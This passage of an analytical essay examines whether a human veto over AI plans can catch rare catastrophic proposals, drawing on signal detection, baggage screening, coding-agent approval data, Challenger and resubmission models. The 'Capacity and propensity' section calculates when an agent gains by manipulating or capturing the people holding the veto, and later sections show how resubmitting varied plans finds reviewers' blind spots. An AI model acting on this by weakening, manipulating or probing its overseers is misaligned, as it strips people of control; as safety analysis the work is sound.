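Yudkowsky restricts the scheme to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that he considered it obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The Last Judge could at best catch an error left in a design that its makers already had strong reasons to trust.

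### Capacity and propensity

Everything so far assumes that the proposer does not try to weaken the veto. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, asks when a capable AI agent would have a reason to do so. He defines effective veto power as the capacity to intervene (an off switch exists and works) combined with the propensity to intervene (how likely people are to use it). If either is zero, so is the effective veto power. In the setter model, a veto holder known to be unwilling to refuse gets an outcome of 10, the same as with no veto.

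Clark's central claim is that human override is a cost to a capable agent under a very wide range of goals. Write X for how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v for the probability of an intervention and L for the average loss when one happens. Then

expected achievement = X − v × L

If X is 100 units, v is 5% and L is 80 units, the agent's expected result is 96 units. If v fell to 2%, the expected result would rise to 98.4. Whatever the units measure, the agent does better when people are less likely to intervene, other things equal.

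This incentive need not lead to action. Clark compares accepting the veto with three alternatives: becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing them. Suppose a campaign of influence uses up 0.2 units and has a 50% chance of cutting v from 5% to 2%. The expected gain is 1.2 units, or 1 unit net. If people detect the campaign and shut the agent down, it loses 80 units instead of the 4 it would lose on average by accepting the veto. The campaign is then worth trying only if the chance of provoking a shutdown is below about 1.3%. Removing humanity would recover at most 4 units. Even if it required no resources and was certain to succeed, it would leave the agent worse off as long as the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people supply are worth more to the agent than that.

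The most doubtful of the claim's several assumptions is that the agent's goal is "settled". By this Clark means that the agent doesn't expect an override to teach it anything useful or to catch its mistakes. Suppose that some overrides set the agent back 80 units by stopping good work, while others save it 80 by catching an error. If more than half are of the second kind, the agent achieves more of its goal with oversight. An agent could therefore be completely certain of its goal and still welcome the veto because it knows that it makes mistakes. Clark accepts this, and says it is contested how common settled agents are. The claim also doesn't cover the robot in the off-switch game, which is uncertain about what the human wants.

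The claim also assumes a goal that takes time and depends on the agent's continued operation. The veto doesn't hinder an agent that can finish its task before anyone could intervene. Clark further assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes consistently and maximises an expected value. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between certain outcomes, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown, and Clark concedes that his argument doesn't apply to them. Given these conditions, he calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. "Almost any goal" is therefore accurate only for agents that already regard people's objections as interference.

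The formula understates the incentive in one respect, because it counts only the interventions that happen. The proposer in the setter model settles for 6 instead of 10 without any intervention. An agent that holds back its preferred plans to avoid a veto loses something even when v is zero. Including that loss would give such an agent more reason to weaken the veto, especially where the veto most affected its proposals.

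Clark's more original argument is about agents with benevolent goals. An agent that aims at human welfare can't achieve it by destroying humanity, but it might still manipulate the few people who hold the veto. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, the harm to those few barely changes the total. Clark supposes that 20,000 people at AI companies and regulators oversee a system that affects 8.1 billion, a ratio of about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation destroyed all of the overseers' welfare, any gain above about 2.5 millionths of the goal would outweigh the loss. This comparison assumes that the most the agent could achieve is equal to humanity's total welfare. The argument fails if living under unaccountable control makes everyone worse off, or if the goal forbids manipulation, so it is best read as a warning about goals that neither count that harm nor forbid manipulation.

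People may stop using a veto because they have watched an agent closely and found it trustworthy, or because the agent has distorted what they see. Clark calls the second case capture, and notes that overseers can't tell from the agent's behaviour which case they are in. The number of rejections falls in both. Planting a disastrous plan among the real ones could reveal the difference, but only if the agent can't recognise the test and warn the reviewer.

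## Recognising the rare disaster

Premise 4 of the objection is that a person can recognise the proposals that would cause extreme harm, and stop them. In the example of the thousand plans, a veto does better than switching the system off only if the reviewer misses fewer than about 1 in 2,000 ruinous plans. Psychologists have measured for two decades how often people miss rare targets, and developers of AI coding agents have recently begun to measure it too. In most of these tests, people miss at least a tenth of the targets, and in some they miss nearly all.

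### Misses, false rejections and the threshold

In signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists took up in the 1950s, a reviewer's mistakes depend on sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell ruinous plans from harmless ones. The threshold is how dangerous a plan has to look before the reviewer rejects it. Rejecting a ruinous plan is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a harmless plan is a false rejection. A lower threshold turns some misses into hits but causes more false rejections, so reducing both kinds of mistake requires better sensitivity.

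The best threshold depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the plan leads to disaster, given what the reviewer found, G the gain if the plan is harmless and L the loss if it leads to disaster. The default outcome is worth 0.

1. Accepting the plan has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL.
2. Rejecting it has a value of 0.
3. Rejecting is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)G.

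Rearranging gives the rule

reject if p > G / (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a harmless plan gains half a unit and a disaster loses 10 units, the threshold is about 1 in 21. With the example's loss of 1,000,000 units, it falls to about 1 in two million.

Before any examination, each plan in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous, which is 2,000 times the threshold. The reviewer should therefore reject a plan unless examining it turns up evidence at least 2,000 times as likely to come from a harmless plan as from a ruinous one.

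This rule can block many good plans. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each plan is. These impressions follow a bell curve for harmless plans and another for ruinous plans, with the same width but a higher centre. The table describes four reviewers by the share of plans they would judge correctly if half of all plans were ruinous and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. In the example, each reviewer uses the threshold that is best for it.

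| Correct on an even mix | Harmless plans rejected | Ruinous plans accepted | Gain over switching off (units per plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 99.7% | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.0005 |
| 93% | 85% | 1 in 36,000 | 0.05 |
| 97.7% | 46% | 1 in 21,000 | 0.22 |
| 99.4% | 16% | 1 in 34,000 | 0.39 |

Even the weakest of these reviewers does no harm, because someone who knows their own limits can reject nearly everything. But the reviewer who is right 97.7% of the time on an even mix of harmless and ruinous plans has to reject almost half of the harmless ones. About 460 of every 461 rejected plans would be harmless, and colleagues would probably find this reviewer obstructive. If the reviewer gave in to them and used the threshold that suits an even mix, 2.3% of the ruinous plans would get through, and the system would be about 22 units per plan worse than switching it off.

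### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner imitated baggage screening by asking people to search for tools among pictures of other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

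People seem to see rare targets about as well as common ones but to demand more evidence before reporting them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, sensitivity was much the same, but the threshold for reporting them rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

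Raising the threshold when targets are rare is sensible for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of the images contain a target, the searcher should report one whenever the evidence favours it at all. If 1% do, the evidence should be at least 99 times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. But this adjustment ignores the stakes. In the example, the rarity of ruin is a reason to demand 999 times as much evidence before rejecting a plan, while the size of the loss is a reason to demand two million times less. People in these experiments readily adjusted for rarity. They also respond to stakes, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect in search tasks. A reviewer of catastrophic plans would need a far larger correction.

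Experience can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone who reviews plans gets the same kind of feedback each time an approved plan turns out well.

Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2–5% of images, which is common compared with many real disasters. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined much rarer targets using data from millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

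Ruinous plans make up 0.1% of plans in the example, which puts them in the rarer group. A reviewer who missed 73% of them would leave an expected loss of 730 units per plan. People playing a game on their phones have little reason to be careful, so a professional might do much better. But the players missed a larger share of the rarer kinds of item, even though they were finding other illegal items all the time. A reviewer who regularly catches ordinary faults may likewise be poorly prepared for a kind of disaster that almost never comes up.

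The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses are also slips of the hand by people used to pressing the "absent" button. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for disasters that are obvious to anyone who looks.

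### Fake threats

Many airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem more common. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a fake. Airports also use the results to assess screeners. Under European rules, screeners who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

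In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of fakes among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those in bags.

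A screener can therefore score well partly by learning what fakes look like. Results from more realistic tests have been much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure matches the results of undercover tests reported in 2015, in which agents got mock weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of the agents themselves, so the X-ray screeners weren't responsible for every miss.

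Fakes can improve the detection of real targets, but the benefit is narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 fakes (displays with known targets) helped them find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms, the equivalent of false rejections. In a later experiment, students looked for two different letters, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared among the fakes. Eye tracking suggested that the fakes drew people's attention to the features of the more common letter.

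Planting ruinous plans among the real ones should therefore make reviewers better at recognising plans of the same kind. It would help much less with disasters nobody thought to plant, and a good score on the planted plans would be little evidence that reviewers could recognise those disasters.

Several other remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at. It disappeared when people had to pick out the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was there. But this method flags an item in every image, and the effect came back once researchers asked whether that item was a real target. Ranking plans by danger might similarly help a reviewer decide where to look, but someone would still have to accept or reject each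 plan.

### When people overrule a machine

Experiments with images leave out much of what a reviewer knows about a real case. Field studies of people who can overrule an algorithm include that knowledge, and their results are mixed.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, helped by a program that scores the risk to the child. A technical fault had made the program display some incorrect scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores, they found that screeners had been less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

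In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers got worse results by overruling a hiring test. The 15 firms they studied had introduced a test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant, but those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

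The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in 1954, gave a well-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is rare, easy to verify and nearly decisive, and the formula has no data on it. But Meehl also found that formulas usually predicted at least as well as trained clinicians, so people who feel that a case is special are often wrong.

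The child-welfare screeners had heard what the callers said, which wasn't among the program's inputs and sometimes included an unusual fact that justified overriding its prediction. The hiring managers probably relied more on impressions from interviews, which are poor predictors of how long someone will stay in a job.

The standard for a useful veto can be much lower than the standard for an accurate prediction. Overruling a yes-or-no formula makes decisions more accurate only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where people overrule it. In the example, rejecting a plan is worthwhile if the plan has more than a one in two million chance of being ruinous, so a reviewer could be right to reject plans even if almost none of them would have been ruinous. The hiring study is a better argument against letting people make exceptions in ordinary decisions than against letting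 them stop a possible catastrophe.

A greater danger for a veto is that people defer to the machine when they shouldn't. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. People may do nothing because the system gave no warning, or follow its mistaken instructions, as Patriot missile crews have done. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system to prosecute 736 sub-postmasters for theft and fraud. A software fault was a far more likely explanation than hundreds of dishonest sub-postmasters, but the people in charge trusted the system.

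### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

A veto is most likely to work when the danger is easy to recognise and someone checks every action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set up these conditions in *Trial without Error*, using three Atari games that a program was learning to play by trial and error. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game and blocked any catastrophic move before it took effect. The researchers then trained a second program, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking at full speed.

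| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1 |

Without any oversight, the learning program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalising catastrophes without blocking them reduced their number but never eliminated them. In Pong, the program would learn to avoid catastrophes, then gradually forget how bad they were and cause them again.

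The researchers adjusted the Blocker's threshold much as signal detection theory recommends. They could start with a very low threshold, which also blocked many safe moves, and raise it until the learning program could make progress. This was enough for Pong, where the Blocker stopped even a program the researchers had trained to seek out catastrophes.

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the program replay part of the first level and score more points. After 16 million frames, an early version of the system found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker didn't recognise. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human decisions. Retraining on the corrected frames cut the death rate by a factor of 20. So a proposer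 that can keep trying after a rejection may find a reviewer's blind spots by chance.

The amount of human labour depends on how rare the catastrophes are:

time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Each decision took 0.8 seconds and one in 166 involved a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with more varied dangers, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year.

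Training a reviewer therefore takes more human work when the proposer is safer. In the thousand-plan example, a person who spent ten minutes on each plan would need about 20,000 hours, or ten working years, to see 120 ruinous ones. The person would also have to recognise them all without help. The Atari experiment made recognition easy by including only catastrophes that a person could see coming and avert at the last moment.

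### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask their users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests early in 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve nearly every request aren't necessarily careless, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send requests to an automated reviewer, which approves about 99% of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within limits that required no approval. The reviewer rejected seven of the other 720 and approved the rest.

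Planting dangerous requests gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

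The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than ordinary users, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted people to adopt. These are good reasons to doubt that real users miss exactly 86% of dangerous commands. But they don't explain why testers caught fewer as a session went on, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning. A more likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests.

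Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to one decision about the whole task than to a long series of small ones.

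Some users remove the veto altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Filtering out routine requests should make human review more effective, because the remaining requests are fewer and more likely to matter. In OpenAI's illustration, only three of the 10,000 actions reached the user, compared with 720 under manual approval. But the user has no chance to veto a dangerous action that the automated reviewer wrongly approves.

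### Reviewers in series

If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation can add more reviewers. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the effect in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it, while in a polyarchy one acceptance is enough. Suppose n reviewers make mistakes independently, each with a miss rate of m and a false rejection rate of f.

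| | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | mⁿ | 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ |
| Polyarchy | 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ | fⁿ |

If each reviewer misses 10% of ruinous plans and rejects 5% of harmless ones, a hierarchy of four reviewers misses only 1 in 10,000 ruinous plans, which is few enough for the example. But the four together also reject 18.5% of the harmless plans.

Auto mode's two automated stages work like a polyarchy, in that an action goes ahead if either stage accepts it. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower stage reconsiders anything the filter would block. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone rejected 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

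If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth having only when a dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false rejection. Anthropic notes that a false rejection usually makes the agent retry once. Deleting a company's main database could easily do more harm than 780 retries, so the stricter filter may be better for such actions.

Miss rates multiply only when the reviewers' errors are independent. If two reviewers each have a miss rate of m, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share of ruinous plans that gets past both is

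m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two people each miss 10% of ruinous plans and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of them. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors nearly doubles that share, to 1.9%. If 2% of ruinous plans look harmless to everyone, the expected loss in the example never falls below 20 units per plan, however many people check.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands can be used to estimate the benefit of adding a human reviewer to an automated one. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of these. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, 110 would still have got through, reducing the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 9.5%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of those that auto mode missed, so they were less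 likely to catch the commands that needed a second reviewer.

Experiments with pairs of human searchers have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one in which working in pairs didn't help people find rare targets, while Becker and colleagues cite another in which a second reader did help. In breast screening, adding a second reader worked at least as well as adding fake cases, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

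Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they rely on different information. Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. It performed worse in tests where it also received the explanations and the results of earlier actions. If several people rely only on the proposer's account of a plan, and that account is wrong, they are likely to miss the same disaster.

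## Resubmission after a rejection

So far we have assumed that reviewers see each ruinous plan only once. But a rejected proposer can resubmit the plan, reword it, take it to someone else or wait for a better moment. One acceptance is enough for the plan to go ahead, so reviewers have to reject it every time.

If the reviewer has a miss rate of m and judges each attempt afresh, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − m)^n. Therefore

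chance of acceptance within n attempts = 1 − (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 1%, a ruinous plan has about a 50% chance of acceptance within 69 attempts and a 90% chance within 230. The thousand-plan example requires an overall miss rate below 1 in 2,000, so if proposers can try ten times, the miss rate on each attempt must be below about 1 in 20,000. Automated proposers make the problem more pressing because they can revise and resubmit a plan with very little effort.

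Resubmission helps good plans too, as it does in a polyarchy. A harmless plan that a reviewer rejects 5% of the time has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being rejected three times in a row.

### Consistent and inconsistent reviewers

Resubmitting a rejected plan unchanged will not get it approved if the reviewer always gives the same plan the same verdict. The table compares four cases, each with a miss rate of 1% on the first attempt.

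| Case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 69 attempts | 230 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges every attempt afresh | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Reviewer never changes a verdict | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewer always rejects 90% of ruinous plans, and accepts the rest 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer always accepts one of 100 versions of the plan, and the proposer tries each in turn | 1% | 10% | 69% | 100% |

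In the last case the reviewer is perfectly consistent, but the proposer does better than chance by never repeating a version that has failed. The proposer does even better if the reviewer gives reasons for each refusal. If each reason ruled out half of the remaining versions, the proposer would succeed by the seventh attempt. The program that found a blind spot in the Road Runner Blocker had no such guidance and relied on making a great many attempts.

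Real reviewers are partly consistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, secretly sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of them. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. That chance would have been 22.7% if the verdicts had been unrelated and zero if they had always agreed. By these figures, a second attempt raised the share of papers with at least one acceptance from 22.7% to 34.2%.

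An earlier run of the experiment, in 2014, gave similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the two committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, which was still better than the 23.5% expected from random choice. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, so reviewers may well be more consistent about obvious disasters, but the disasters that matter here are hard to recognize.

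### The Challenger teleconference

A proposal can also succeed on the second attempt because the standard for judging it has changed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the booster joints, and stiff O-rings might seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. On the coldest previous launch the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not flying below that temperature.

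The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, pieced together the rest of the teleconference from testimony. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and said it might ground the shuttle until April. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

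The private caucus lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. When the call resumed, Kilminster said the temperature evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

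The plan did not change during that half-hour, and the evidence hardly did. Mason recalled one further point, that O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. The main change was in the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the managers instead tried to prove that the motor would fail. They couldn't, but a review that required such proof would reject few dangerous plans.

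Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the private caucus, which he calls an unethical forum for the decision.

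The first refusal also never reached the officials with the final say over the launch, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F if he had known about it. The delay would have been minor compared with the risk, since Thiokol had suggested waiting only a few hours in an earlier call that day.

### Ireland votes again

Ireland has to hold a referendum before ratifying major changes to the European Union's treaties. Its voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008, but approved each in a second vote.

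| Referendum | Yes votes | No votes | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 453,461 | 529,478 | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Nice, October 2002 | 906,202 | 534,887 | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 752,451 | 862,415 | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 1,214,268 | 594,606 | 67.1% | 58% |

Before Ireland's second vote on the Treaty of Nice, the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned that voters offered the same choice might ask "which part of the word No does the government not understand?" The government set up a public forum on Europe and tightened parliamentary scrutiny of European business. It also obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality at a summit in Seville. Gilland points out in *Ireland's Second Referendum on the Treaty of Nice, October 2002* that the declaration had no legal status and that its safeguards already existed. The constitutional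 amendment made a firmer change by ruling out joining a common defence without another referendum, according to a government statement in the CVCE archive of documents on European integration.

The Yes vote doubled, while the No vote rose by only about 5,400. Gilland attributes most of the higher turnout to a more vigorous Yes campaign. The result seems to have reversed mainly because more supporters voted, although some voters may have changed their minds without it showing in the totals.

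Before the second Lisbon vote, the government negotiated guarantees on taxation, neutrality, abortion and workers' rights, and kept an Irish member on the European Commission. The treaty's text stayed the same, as the Electoral Commission's *Referendum on the Twenty-Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* acknowledges, but its legal and political context had changed. Unemployment had also risen from 6.2% to 12.9%. The No vote fell by nearly 268,000, so many earlier No voters must have changed their minds or stayed at home.

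The treaty's supporters had also learned from their defeat. FitzGibbon's *The Second Referendum on the Treaty of Lisbon* describes new campaign groups aimed at women and young people, most of whom had voted No. Support rose from 42% to 64% among women and from 41% to 62% among the young. This alone doesn't show that the second result was less legitimate. Voters said they were better informed, and one purpose of asking again is to let them change their minds for good reasons.

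Second votes were also lawful and familiar in Ireland, which had already voted more than once on divorce and abortion. Opponents could still fairly complain that a Yes led to ratification but a No led to another vote, so they had to win twice to block a treaty. If each vote had been an independent coin toss, each treaty would have had a 75% chance of ratification.

### Bargaining after a refusal

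Resubmission can help the veto holder if a refusal leads to a better offer. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) extends the setter model to a proposer who can keep making offers but doesn't know the veto holder's ideal outcome.

Suppose both sides are patient, the default is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 10. The proposer thinks there is a 90% chance that the veto holder's ideal is 7 and a 10% chance that it is 4. A veto holder whose ideal is 4 will accept anything up to 8, while one whose ideal is 7 would accept even 10 rather than keep the default.

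- With a single final offer, the proposer does best to offer 10, which passes 90% of the time, for an average outcome of 9.
- If the proposer starts high and comes down after each refusal, a veto holder whose ideal is 7 can wait for an offer of 8. The proposer then gets no more than about 8 on average.
- The proposer can instead "leapfrog", by first offering slightly less than 4. Someone whose ideal is 4 accepts. A refusal reveals that the ideal is 7, so the proposer offers 10 and has no reason to come down. The average outcome is about 9.4.

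Refusing helps the veto holder in the second case because the proposer can't commit to standing firm. In the third, the proposer learns from the refusal how much the veto holder will tolerate. Ali and colleagues prove that under some conditions, the proposer does nearly as well by leapfrogging as it would if it could commit to a plan for all future offers.

The veto holder can't commit either. If a veto holder whose ideal is 7 could bind itself to refuse everything else, the proposer would offer 7, since that is better than 0. Because it can't, the proposer knows that the veto holder will eventually accept 10 rather than end up with 0. Being able to commit to a refusal is therefore most valuable against offers that are bad but still better than the default. A reviewer who recognises a ruinous plan needs no such commitment, because accepting the plan would be worse than rejecting it however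 often it comes back, but the reviewer could still approve it by mistake or under pressure.

### New evidence

Defenders of resubmission can reply that proposals often improve this way. Engineers fix faults, researchers run further trials, and governments obtain concessions. A permanent refusal would also rule out building the dam once better information arrives. The value of another attempt then depends on what the proposer has added since the last one.

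*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research to persuade a regulator to approve a product. Both see all the results. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, while the regulator gains only if it is good. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they relate to stages in the history of American drug regulation.

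If the company can apply only once, it stops its research as soon as the evidence is just enough for the regulator to approve. Approval at that point leaves the regulator no better off on average than rejection, much as the voters in the setter model gain nothing over the default. If the regulator can ask for more evidence, it insists on a higher standard and does better. But the company, expecting extra costs, abandons unpromising research sooner.

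In the third arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard in advance. In the model, it chooses a more lenient standard than a regulator who can keep asking for more evidence, because a standard within reach persuades the company to continue its research. Both sides are better off as a result. Promising to approve once the evidence is good enough protects the regulator better than making a rejection final after one application.

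This result depends on the shared record. When every trial is public, a company can't discard nine bad trials and submit only the tenth. Launch managers don't have this protection if they never hear that a contractor first refused.

### Making a refusal last

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With a miss rate of 1%, a limit of three attempts lets through at most 3% of ruinous plans, and a reviewer who rejects 5% of harmless plans would permanently block hardly any of them. Someone then has to decide how much a plan must change to count as a new one, because the limit is useless if a new title is enough and blocks real improvements if no revision is ever enough.

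A stricter standard from the start can keep out weak papers without a limit on resubmissions. In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) model authors who know how good their papers are and can resubmit them indefinitely to reviewers who make random errors. Suppose acceptance is worth ten times as much as publishing elsewhere, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10%. An author then gains by resubmitting any paper with more than about a 1.1% chance of acceptance per round, and every such paper eventually gets in. The conference must therefore set its bar above the quality it wants in order to keep out weak papers. They call this difference the resubmission gap.

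The same adjustment works for vetoes if errors are independent across attempts. The reviewer who judges 97.7% of an even mix correctly rejects about 5% of harmless plans when the threshold misses 1% of ruinous ones. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% keeps the total risk of approving a ruinous plan over ten attempts at about 1%, but raises false rejections to 18% per attempt. Harmless plans can be resubmitted too, and only about 3% of them would be rejected twice. However, a reviewer whose judgment of a plan never changes would reject the same 18% every time.

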